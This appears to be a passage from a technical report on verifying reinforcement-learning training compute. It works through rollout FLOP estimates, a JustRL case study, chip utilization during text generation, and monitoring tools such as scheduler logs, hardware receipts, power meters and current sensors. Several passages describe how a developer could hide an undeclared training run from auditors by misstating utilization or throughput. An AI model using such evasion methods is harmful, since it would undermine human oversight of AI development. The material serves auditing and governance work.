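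Other methods discard rollouts by design. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, including Critique-GRPO, which makes a second attempt after each first attempt but trains on only the best second attempt, along with all the first ones. With eight first attempts, it generates 16 rollouts and trains on nine. In the paper's own method, the model retries only when it judges that its first attempt fell short, so the settings alone don't determine the number of rollouts. When training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks, this method used 22,300 training tokens per sample, while ordinary GRPO used 44,141.

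A developer may also generate attempts before the run begins. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts the compute used to sample attempts at a hard problem until the model finds a correct solution to learn from. If the theorem prover needed 100 attempts for each of 50,000 problems, finding the solutions would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6% of the basic estimate. A recipe that started at the first training step would omit this compute.

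A developer can train on the same rollouts more than once. Each extra pass adds 6N per token without generating new rollouts, so a second pass raises the example run's total by 60%.

Some backward passes do not update the model. *GradAlign* (2026) describes a method for choosing useful problems to train on. In each round, the model attempts 5,120 candidate problems, and the software computes how each would change the weights before selecting 1,280. This selection accounts for about 40% of the FLOP in the method's compute breakdown. If a developer declared only the selected problems, an auditor would find a large but innocent discrepancy.

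**Judge models and tests.** A program can check a formal proof with little or no use of AI chips, but many tasks need another model to judge the answer. Judging takes about 2 × the judge's active parameters × the tokens it reads and writes, in FLOP. If a judge with 100 billion active parameters reads every 10,000-token rollout and writes 500 tokens about it, judging adds 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP to the example run, which is more than training on the rollouts takes.

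Judges take up a lot of hardware in practice as well. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) used eight chips for its reinforcement-learning runs, four of them for the judge. The number of judge calls can also differ from the number of rollouts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, some answers needed two calls, and the software repeated any calls that failed. That study left judging out of its FLOP total and could not report how much compute the calls used. Tests during training would add much less in the example run, about 0.4% if the prover were tested every 50 steps on 500 problems with 16 attempts at each.

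**Changing length.** Models often write longer or shorter answers as training proceeds. Suppose the theorem prover's rollouts grow steadily from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The average is still 10,000, but an auditor who sampled only the first steps would estimate 40% of the correct total, and one who sampled only the last steps would estimate 160%. The recipe should therefore state the number of tokens at each step, and the auditor should re-run samples from the beginning, middle and end of training.

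### Testing the method on JustRL

*JustRL* (He, Qu et al., 2025) reports a reinforcement-learning run in unusual detail. The developers used GRPO to improve the mathematical ability of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had produced by distillation. The run had 4,380 steps, each with 256 problems and eight rollouts per problem, so the model generated about 9 million rollouts. A simple program checked the answers. The developers used no reference model and did not filter out uninformative groups of rollouts.

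The paper does not give the total number of tokens, but it plots the average response length, which began at about 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed there. If the average was 6,000 for the first 1,000 steps and 4,500 afterwards, the model generated about 43 billion tokens. With one scoring pass to recover the original probabilities, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. Attention adds about 14%, for a total of 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

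He and colleagues report using 32 Nvidia A800 chips for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 chip-hours, and give no figure in FLOP. An A800 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chips could have done at most about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. The estimate is just under 6% of that maximum.

A gap this large does not suggest that anything was wrong, because chips rarely come near their peak rate, especially when they generate text. But an outsider could not confirm from the calculation alone that the chips did only the declared work. Besides the token total, the published recipe omits the average prompt length, the compute used for any tests during training, the exact running time, and whether the software made a separate scoring pass.

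An auditor might mistake the paper's "token budget" of 1.4 × 10^11 tokens for the missing token total. The budget is the number of tokens that 9 million rollouts would use if every one filled the 16,000-token limit. He and colleagues use it to compare their method with others, and it works reasonably well for that. For rival methods that discard groups, they had to assume that half the rollouts were lost, following an estimate from another project. As a declaration of tokens used, the budget would be more than three times the true figure, which would leave room for two more runs of the same size.

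They also give the model 256 problems at a time but update the weights on 64 at a time, so each step has four updates. Each update uses a different quarter of the rollouts, so the four updates together make one pass over the data. An auditor who mistook this for four passes would put the training compute at 24N FLOP per token instead of 6N.

### Rebuilding one JustRL step

A later study, *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* by Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), offers a better check. The researchers measured how fast generation, scoring and training ran on a single Nvidia A6000, and calculated the chip-hours needed for a full JustRL step of 2,048 rollouts. They did this for the DeepSeek model and for OpenMath-Nemotron, a second 1.5-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues had trained with the same settings.

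| Part of one step | FLOP per token in the formula | DeepSeek model, A6000-hours | Nemotron model, A6000-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation, in large batches | 2N | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| Scoring pass for original probabilities | 2N | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Training | 6N | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| Total, as reported | 10N | 1.48 | 3.31 |

The formula works well for scoring and training. It predicts that training takes three times as long as a scoring pass, and the measured ratio is about four. The difference probably comes from activation recomputation, which Yang and colleagues used to save memory. A full extra forward pass would raise training compute from 6N to 8N, which is four times the compute for scoring.

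Counting operations is a poor way to estimate how long generation takes. Generating the DeepSeek model's rollouts took about as many operations as scoring them, but more than five times as long. When the researchers instead assumed that each of 32 chips generated its own batch of 64 rollouts, generation took 1.60 A6000-hours, 11 times as long as scoring.

The Nemotron column shows how much the compute needed depends on the starting model. Nemotron and the DeepSeek model are about the same size and were trained with the same settings, but a step took 2.2 times as much compute with Nemotron because its responses averaged 9,579 tokens, compared with 4,472 for the DeepSeek model. An auditor who had only the settings would have expected a step to take the same compute for both models.

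Nemotron's run was shorter, at 3,440 steps, but multiplying the number of steps by the reconstructed compute per step suggests that it should still have needed 1.4 to 1.8 times as many chip-hours as the DeepSeek run. He and colleagues report about 15 days on 32 chips for both. The discrepancy could be innocent, since the times are approximate, the rollout lengths come from one sample for each model, and the chips may have spent much of their time on work that the reconstruction omits. In an audit, it would still be a good reason to ask for the job records.

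For the whole DeepSeek run, the reconstruction comes to between 6,500 and 10,200 A6000-hours. The A800 has about twice the A6000's peak arithmetic rate, so this is roughly a quarter to a half of the reported chip-hours. Yang and colleagues left out communication between chips, copying new weights to the generators, reward checking, tests and saving checkpoints, and including these would narrow the gap. Timing a small sample of the work gave an estimate within a factor of two to four of the reported chip-hours, while dividing the FLOP estimate by the chips' peak rate gave one that was off by a factor of about 17.

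## Converting operations into chip time when most of it goes to rollouts

An auditor converts a FLOP count into chip-hours by dividing it by the operations a chip actually does in an hour, which is its peak rate multiplied by its utilization. In the JustRL case, dividing by the peak rate alone gave an estimate about 17 times too low. Rollouts probably account for much of that error, because generating text uses a far smaller share of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. The share also varies a lot between runs, so the auditor can't look up a standard figure.

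### Why generation uses so little arithmetic

A language model must generate tokens one at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read from memory the model's weights and the stored context (the saved intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the rollout). Reading usually takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the parts of the chip that do arithmetic spend most of their time waiting for data.

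The theorem prover in the example run has 30 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each. Suppose the developer runs it on a chip that can do 10^15 operations per second and read 3,000 GB of memory per second. Reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, and the chip could do 2 × 10^13 operations in that time. Producing one token takes 6 × 10^10 operations, or 0.3% of that.

Software can improve on this by generating many rollouts together, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. But each rollout has its own stored context. With a fairly compact attention design, this would take up about 1 GB for a rollout that is 5,000 tokens long so far, which is the average point in the example run. Under these assumptions, the chip would perform as follows:

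| Rollouts generated together | Memory read to add one token to each | Time | Utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 GB | 20 ms | 0.3% |
| 5 | 65 GB | 22 ms | 1.4% |
| 20 | 80 GB | 27 ms | 4.5% |
| 80 | 140 GB | 47 ms | 10% |

A chip with 80 GB of memory has room for the weights and about 20 rollouts, so its utilization stays below 5%. With 140 GB, it could hold 80 rollouts and reach 10%. Adding more memory would help less and less, and utilization could never pass 18%, because each extra rollout adds another gigabyte to read. Real systems are more complicated because developers often split one model across several chips, but even in this simple case, the amount of memory changes the chip time for the same rollouts by a factor of more than two.

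Training passes avoid this problem because all 10,000 tokens of the rollout already exist, so the chip can process them together after reading the weights once. The forward pass alone needs 0.6 seconds of arithmetic at the peak rate, compared with 20 milliseconds to read the weights. Scoring passes work the same way, which is why Yang and colleagues found that scoring JustRL's rollouts took much less time than generating them. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes arithmetic as the usual limit on training speed and memory as the limit on generation.

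### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Chips are also idle for part of the rollout phase. In the simplest arrangement, the same chips generate all the rollouts for a step and then train on them, and training can't begin until the last rollout has finished. Jacob and colleagues timed the rollouts on a task in which a model answers questions by writing database queries. On eight Nvidia H200 chips, 99% of the rollouts finished within 36 seconds, but the slowest took 157 seconds.

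A few slow rollouts waste time in two ways. Chips that have finished their share sit idle, and chips still working have fewer and fewer rollouts to generate together, so their utilization falls towards the top row of the table. To measure the loss, Jacob and colleagues ran all the rollouts for a step on a single chip, which kept the number generated together as high as possible. From this and the actual training time, they calculated the fewest chip-hours the step could take. Across two tasks and two sets of chips, idle chips accounted for 13% to 30% of chip-hours and shrinking batches for another 2.5% to 10%. Ordinary software achieved 57% to 83% of the best possible speed. The memory limit applies even at that speed, so the waiting lowers an already low utilization. If chips reached 10% utilization while generating but sat idle for half the rollout phase, their average would be 5%.

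Tools make rollout times even more uneven. *Heddle* (2026) reports a coding-agent test in which text-generation time and tool time both varied widely, and the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. A chip can generate other rollouts while one waits for a tool, but near the end of a step there may be no others left to generate.

Many developers reduce the waiting with asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating rollouts while others train. The rollouts then come from slightly outdated weights. When new weights arrive, some systems interrupt unfinished rollouts and reprocess all their tokens before continuing (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *History Rhymes*). This adds FLOP but can reduce the chip-hours a run takes.

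### The example run in chip-hours

Running constantly at its peak rate, the invented chip would need about 2,730 hours for the example run's generation and 10,920 hours for its scoring and training. The table shows more realistic totals, based on 35% utilization for scoring and training and three utilization levels for generation.

| Generation utilization | Generation, chip-hours | Scoring and training, chip-hours | Total | Generation's share |
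| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27,300 | 31,200 | 58,500 | 47% |
| 5% | 54,600 | 31,200 | 85,800 | 64% |
| 3% | 91,000 | 31,200 | 122,200 | 74% |

All three rows describe the same recipe and the same 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Generation is a fifth of the operations, but at 5% utilization it takes nearly two-thirds of the chip time.

Uncertainty about utilization alone can hide a second run. Suppose the developer's software reaches 10% utilization during generation, but the developer tells the auditor it reaches 3%. The auditor would expect the run to take 122,200 chip-hours, when it needs only 58,500. The remaining 63,700 are enough to train another model of the same size for just as long, rewarding it for acting as a general agent. The auditor would find no discrepancy, and the declared numbers of steps, rollouts and tokens would all be true.

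Uncertainty about training utilization matters less in this example than uncertainty about generation utilization, though 35% may be too high for training. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examined 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100 chips and found an average utilization of about 25%. At that rate, scoring and training in the example run would take 43,700 chip-hours, 12,500 more than at 35%. The increase from lowering generation utilization from 10% to 3% is five times as large.

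### Measured shares of rollout time

Published measurements differ more than the three cases above. He, Li and colleagues trained models with 32 billion parameters using GRPO and veRL, an open-source program for reinforcement learning. With responses limited to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. In a mathematics run on 64 chips, the first chip to finish its rollouts sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

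In *SortedRL*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the share of time spent on rollouts at up to 70% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% over the first 60 steps of a run based on production records, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. They attribute the lower share to the shorter responses in those records.

The table applies these shares to the example run. It keeps scoring and training at 31,200 chip-hours and shows how long generation would have to take to reach each share.

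| Source of the share | Rollouts' share of time | Implied generation utilization | Implied total for the example run, chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gholipour and colleagues, production records | 49% | 9.1% | 61,000 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% | 6.3% | 74,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% | 3.7% | 104,000 |
| He, Li and colleagues, code | 84% | 1.7% | 195,000 |
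| He, Li and colleagues, mathematics | 91% | 0.9% | 347,000 |

This comparison is rough, because the real runs may have divided their operations differently and trained at other utilizations, but it suggests that 3% is not a safe lower limit. JustRL supports the same conclusion. It used just under 6% of its chips' peak over the whole run, and at 6% overall, the example run would take about 228,000 chip-hours.

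Agentic runs often use separate groups of chips for rollouts and training, so the rollouts' share of running time may differ from their share of chip-hours. *PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fix software. Rollouts took 81.8% of the running time, even though they had four times as many chips as training did. If the two groups worked in turn, rollouts would make up about 95% of the chip-hours spent working. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a share of hardware instead. In a large agentic run, the machines generating rollouts made up about 80% of the job's resources. An auditor should ask how many chips each group had and how long each group was busy, since a single percentage could refer to time, chip-hours or hardware.

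### Model utilization and hardware utilization

Developers report utilization in two ways, and confusing them can create or hide a gap between the declared recipe and the compute used. Model utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires, while hardware utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs. During training, the two differ mainly because of activation recomputation, in which the software saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass.

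Repeating the entire forward pass (8N FLOP per token instead of 6N) makes HFU a third higher than MFU, but many developers repeat less. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a method that repeats only selected parts. With this method, a model with 22 billion parameters had an MFU of 41.5% and an HFU of 43.7%. The gap can therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to a third, depending on a software setting.

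In the example run, full recomputation would add 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the total. At 35% hardware utilization, that would take 7,800 chip-hours. A developer could declare full recomputation, keep the intermediate results in memory, and use those hours for something else.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25 because of heavy recomputation. In ordinary training, repeating the whole forward pass once would bring the total to only about 1.33 × 10^25. An auditor who found this gap should ask what the remaining 1.7 × 10^24 operations were for, instead of accepting "recomputation" as the explanation for the whole excess.

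Honest developers make mistakes with these figures too. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 256 chips whose software reported an MFU of 26%, while counters built into the chips showed 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and correcting it raised the reported figure to 33%. Scher and Thiergart note that HFU is easier to measure from outside, because calculating MFU requires knowing how many tokens the model processed. A reconciliation is simplest if it lists recomputation as its own line in the expected FLOP and uses HFU throughout.

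Operators also see a reading called "GPU utilization", which is different from both. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), it can stay high while MFU falls when memory is the bottleneck. A chip generating rollouts might therefore appear almost fully busy while using 5% of its arithmetic capacity. An auditor who put GPU utilization into the calculation would expect far too few chip-hours and could wrongly accuse the developer.

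### Narrowing the range with declared settings

The cheapest way to narrow the range is to have the developer declare how its software ran. The recipe should name the generation program and its version, and state:

- how many chips each copy of the model used, and how much memory they had
- how many rollouts a chip could generate together
- the maximum length of a rollout, and what happened to rollouts that reached it
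- whether generation and training took turns or overlapped
- any method used to speed up generation
- how much of the forward pass the software recomputed

These settings can make a large difference to chip time. Jacob and colleagues built software that moves unfinished rollouts onto fewer chips and starts training on the freed chips, which made runs up to 1.36 times as fast. If the developer secretly achieved the same speedup in the example run, it would free about 22,700 of the 85,800 chip-hours. Zhang and colleagues cut the share of time chips stood idle from 74% to under 6%, mainly by changing the order in which the software generated rollouts and trained on them.

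He, Li and colleagues report speeding up reinforcement learning by up to 2.6 times. Their software predicts several tokens at once from earlier rollouts on the same problem, and the model checks them all in a single pass. It also balances long and short rollouts between chips. Wrong predictions waste some arithmetic, so a run using this method can take more FLOP than the formula gives but far fewer chip-hours, a saving that an auditor would miss by comparing only FLOP.

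But even a complete and truthful list of settings doesn't show how fast the software ran. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model that trained slowly on 256 chips because someone had left a debugging option on. Turning it off multiplied utilization by 2.5. A developer might not know to declare something like that. The settings don't determine rollout length either, and its effect can be much larger than it was for the two JustRL models. In *CTRL* (2026), a model in "thinking" mode produced twelve times as many tokens per step as a base model that generated the same number of responses.

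### Benchmarks on the developer's chips

An auditor can get a better estimate by re-running some steps with the declared settings on the same kind of chip and timing each phase. At 5% generation utilization, a step of the example run takes about 43 chip-hours, so timing 20 steps would take about an hour and 40 minutes on 512 chips, or 1% of the full run's chip-hours.

The benchmark has to resemble the real run closely. A test on one or two chips, like Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of JustRL, would leave out most of the waiting and the communication between chips. When the model being trained is an agent, its tools have to run at their normal speed. As with token counts, the samples should come from different points in the run. In He, Li and colleagues' mathematics run, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in 320 steps. Chips have to read more stored context to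 generate longer rollouts, so generation utilization could have changed too.

Results from other hardware may be misleading even for the same task. When Jacob and colleagues tested the database task on two sets of chips, ordinary software reached 57% of the best possible speed on one and 78% on the other.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar use of an operator's own hardware. The operator would run its common, permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code took readings such as power use and network activity. The inspector would compare later readings with these and check the code again if the readings differed. The method is meant to tell different kinds of work apart, but the inspector could also record the speed of rollouts at the same time. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the inspector might struggle to confirm that the operator was showing the real code.

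The developer also has a reason to run the benchmark slowly, because a slower sample leads the auditor to allow more chip-hours for the full run. To counter this, the auditor can estimate the fastest speed the hardware can reach, for instance with the single-chip method that Jacob and colleagues used. If the example run would take 58,500 chip-hours at best, and ordinary software reached 57% to 83% of the best speed, the real run should take between about 70,000 and 103,000 chip-hours. This range is wide, and the percentages come from models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters on no more than eight chips, so they may not hold for large clusters.

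### Throughput logs

Training software usually records how many tokens it generated and how long each phase took, so the auditor can calculate utilization directly. In the example run, 5% generation utilization corresponds to 833 tokens per second per chip. At 500 tokens per second per chip, utilization would be 3%, and at 1,667 it would be 10%.

Logged utilization figures need more care than raw token counts and times. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports that the MFU in veRL's logs covers only weight updates, leaving out generation and the reference model's scoring pass. In the example run, an auditor who applied a logged MFU of 35% to the whole run would expect 39,000 chip-hours instead of 85,800. The formula behind the figure can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a job that reported an MFU of 54% when the chips' counters showed 26%, because the software overestimated the size of some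 layers. The auditor should therefore collect token counts and phase times and do the calculation independently.

Machine failures can leave generated tokens out of the log. In Reflection's agentic run, if a machine failed during a rollout, the software restarted the rollout from the original prompt. A log of finished rollouts would omit the tokens from the abandoned attempt, even though generating them took chip time.

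The largest weakness of a throughput log is that it comes from the run under audit. Suppose the developer secretly generates rollouts for a second model on the same chips during the rollout phase. The declared rollouts slow down, and the log records 500 tokens per second per chip instead of 833. If the auditor takes 500 as the run's normal speed, expected generation time rises from 54,600 to 91,000 chip-hours and the discrepancy disappears. The auditor therefore has to take the expected speed from a benchmark and compare the log against it.

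If the benchmark and the log agree, and together put generation utilization between 4.5% and 5.5%, the example run should take between 80,900 and 91,900 chip-hours. The difference of 11,000 chip-hours is enough for about 260 of the run's 2,000 steps. When the range was 3% to 10%, the difference was enough for more than a complete second run.

If the logged run is much slower than the benchmark, the cause may be innocent, such as a faulty network or a forgotten debugging option. Chip-hours wasted this way can't have trained another model. But the developer's explanation for the delay doesn't show that the chips were waiting, so the auditor needs separate evidence that they were.

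## Measuring the compute that was actually used

To tell whether chips were idle or doing undeclared work, an auditor needs records or measurements of the chips themselves. The operator controls some of these sources completely and others hardly at all. The table lists them by how much trust in the operator they require, from most to least.

| Source | What it measures | Main error | Readiness | How a failure would show |
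| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job-scheduler totals | Chip-hours assigned to each job | Assigned chips may be idle or doing something else | In everyday use | Hours that overlap or are missing; a false label shows nothing |
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, memory use, activity | The operator's software reads them | Counters exist, secure readout does not | Disagreement with an outside meter |
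| Signed hardware receipts | FLOP that went into an output | Depends on how the device counts FLOP | Designs and early prototypes | Broken seals or missing receipts; a stolen signing key shows nothing |
| External power or current sensors | Electricity drawn | Energy per operation varies | Sensors exist, but most tests used one chip | Alarms on declared work, or no alarm on a test run |

### Job-scheduler totals

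A job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records which chips each job had and for how long. If it gave the example run 512 chips for seven days, it would record about 86,000 chip-hours, almost exactly what the recipe needs at 5% generation utilization. But it would record the same total if the chips had been idle for two of those days, or if a second program had been running on them.

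The auditor can list every job on every chip and look for hours that appear twice or not at all. This would catch careless records but not falsely labelled jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference and 20% for training, when it is using the whole facility for one large training run.

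Cryptography can at least prevent undetected edits to records after they are made. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four routes to verification: audit trails that are hard to falsify, human audits, hardware attestation and protection for whistleblowers. In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator keeps the records but gives the verifier a commitment to each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The verifier can later pick records at random and have them examined in a secure environment. The operator could not then change a record undetected, but an entry that was false from the start would still match its code.

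### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the job. Detailed profiling adds far more overhead, and one profiling-based method makes a job take at least 13 times as long, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

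Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They fitted a classifier to these readings to tell training from other workloads. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs as training, which would mean many false alarms across thousands of chips. A classifier fitted to one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on other types. One fitted to a consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so the auditor has to calibrate the classifier on hardware similar to the chips being audited.

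The classifier identifies what kind of work a chip is doing, but not how much. Even a perfect classifier would label the example run's rollouts as inference, and rollouts take up 64% of the run's chip time at 5% generation utilization.

The bigger problem is trust. The operator's software reads the counters and could report false values, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that no improvement to the classifier would fix this. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware will stop an operator from altering the readings. The secure readout and firmware needed for this do not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

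In the meantime, an auditor can compare the chip's reported power with the reading from an external meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 49 workloads on one desktop computer, using an ordinary smart plug. A persistent mismatch would be a warning sign, but a match would not show whether the other counters were accurate.

### Signed receipts and counting FLOP across chips

Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a small security device to each AI chip, inside a case that would show if someone had tampered with it. They call the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In their main design, the device handles all data entering and leaving the chip and can sign a statement of how much computing went into an output.

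Counting FLOP for a single chip is fairly simple, but a large run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The proposed count works like this:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory. The device starts a session with a new ID and sets its counter to zero.
2. As the chip works, the device adds the chip's FLOP to the counter.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the device attaches its whole log, which has one line for every session that could have contributed to the data.
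4. The receiving device adds any sessions it has not seen before. If it already has a line for a session, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, the device signs a certificate containing the log. The sum of the lines is the compute that could have gone into the data.

Keeping a separate line for each chip avoids double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one running total, B would add A's 2,000 to its own 1,000 and send back 3,000, which A would add to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate lines, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. In a real training run, the error would grow very fast. Two chips that added each other's totals after every exchange would double them each time, so ten exchanges would multiply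 each total by about a thousand. A log with separate lines for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

Data from outside the cluster must be checked separately, because it could contain the results of earlier uncounted computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device record a fingerprint of all incoming data. An auditor would then have to confirm where the data came from, or that it had existed for some minimum time. If a rule capped each run at 10^26 FLOP and required incoming data to be three months old, reaching 10^27 FLOP by restarting from earlier results would take at least 30 months.

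They also note that the count might miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem. If a chip discards one rollout and later sends another, its log should include the FLOP for both, because the counter covers everything since the chip was switched on. But the log would omit the FLOP for any rollouts the chip discarded after its last message.

A certificate puts an upper limit on the compute behind one model, so it suits a rule about models better than an account of a facility's total compute. If a chip served customers and then joined a training run without restarting, the certificate would include the FLOP from serving. Two models trained on the same chips could also list the same sessions, so an auditor who added up their certificates would count that work twice. To get a facility's total, the auditor would need to match the session IDs and count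 each session once.

A signed receipt would be only as accurate as the device's method of measuring FLOP, which might use the chip's counters, the code the chip ran, or an estimate based on power. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimate that chips with built-in devices would take about four to eight years to replace older hardware in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Devices added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but easier to separate from the chips.

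### What a power meter can establish

An auditor can install its own power meter where the operator's software can't reach it. Because every operation uses energy, the reading gives an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chips could have done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies a lot. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Number precision changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two.

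They then worked out how much undeclared work a meter could fail to exclude, assuming that the declared work really ran:

undeclared operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per undeclared operation

The undeclared work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The worst case is when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. If the auditor has confirmed that this work used 16-bit numbers, it took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The least energy-intensive undeclared operation took 0.51 picojoules. Uncertainty about idle energy adds 0.26 of the chip's capacity to the limit on undeclared work, which is therefore 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

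The meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity here means the chip's full speed in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The 116% figure is a theoretical worst case that may not be achievable. In a test, undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity passed the energy check.

The limit falls as the auditor learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

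| What the auditor knows or assumes | Undeclared work the meter can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Precision of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy used by the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as two typical language-model computations | 7.1% |
| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

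The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet confirm independently. Without that confirmation, re-running the declared work hardly helps, and the limit stays near 100%.

Even 5.9% is a lot for a data centre. In the invented facility with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, it would be about 425,000 chip-hours, more than twice the unexplained remainder. This comparison is only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and leave open how to calculate the limit for a whole facility.

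### Three ways to use sensor readings

Baker and colleagues describe three methods for working out how much of a facility's compute the declared work accounts for. Each assumes that the auditor has already verified that work.

| Method | Total from sensors | Amount explained by declared work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume efficient running | Active chip-hours | Declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × highest plausible MFU) |
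| Estimate operations from power | Operations the chips performed | Declared FLOP × lowest plausible ratio of HFU to MFU |
| Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose readings look like the declared work |

**Assuming efficient running.** This method needs only a count of the hours each chip was active, which an electricity meter on each server could provide. But Baker and colleagues say utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. They propose that the auditor assume a high figure, so that a developer cannot gain spare hours by running its software faster than the auditor expects.

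This assumption can penalize honest developers whose utilization is low. If the example run took 85,800 chip-hours because generation reached only 5% utilization, an auditor who assumed 10% would accept 58,500 and leave 27,300 unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achievable in practice and giving the developer technical help to reach it. This is more practical for ordinary training, where they say an MFU of around 50% is common, than for rollouts, where the best achievable utilization depends heavily on rollout length and memory.

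**Estimating operations from power.** The auditor converts power readings into a count of operations and compares it with the declared FLOP. To allow for recomputation, the auditor assumes a ratio of HFU to MFU. The strictest assumption is a ratio of 1, which allows none. With no allowance, if the example run recomputed the whole forward pass, the declaration would account for 4.9 × 10^22 of the 5.9 × 10^22 operations its chips performed, leaving a sixth unexplained. The rules could cap this ratio, but that would make training less efficient. The ratio is normally 1 for inference, so rollouts normally need no allowance for recomputation.

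Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that it might be possible to estimate the number of operations in a known workload from its power use with only small errors. The A100 measurements a year later, which Baker co-authored, suggest that this would require much more information than a power meter provides.

**Matching signatures.** The auditor learns the pattern of sensor readings, or signature, that each declared job produces, then counts the chip-hours that match it instead of estimating utilization. An honestly declared but inefficient run would pass, because its chip-hours would still match. Baker and colleagues leave open whether someone could fit the same work into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature. If that is possible, the matching chip-hours could include undeclared work.

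### The current and power studies of 2026

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether the current flowing into a chip reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses current through its magnetic field, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which causes a brief dip in power. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

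Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but trained a detector only on permitted work, without examples of forbidden training. The detector flagged anything that didn't look like permitted work. This is the signature method, with the signatures recorded on the monitored chip itself, as Scher and Thiergart had suggested. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

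The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a separate day of recordings, in which short episodes of training alternated with permitted inference. The detector raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

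The false-alarm result is weaker than it appears because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The one alarm came during that idle time. The detector raised no alarms during text generation, but it monitored less than half an hour of it, so the true rate during generation could be as high as about six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

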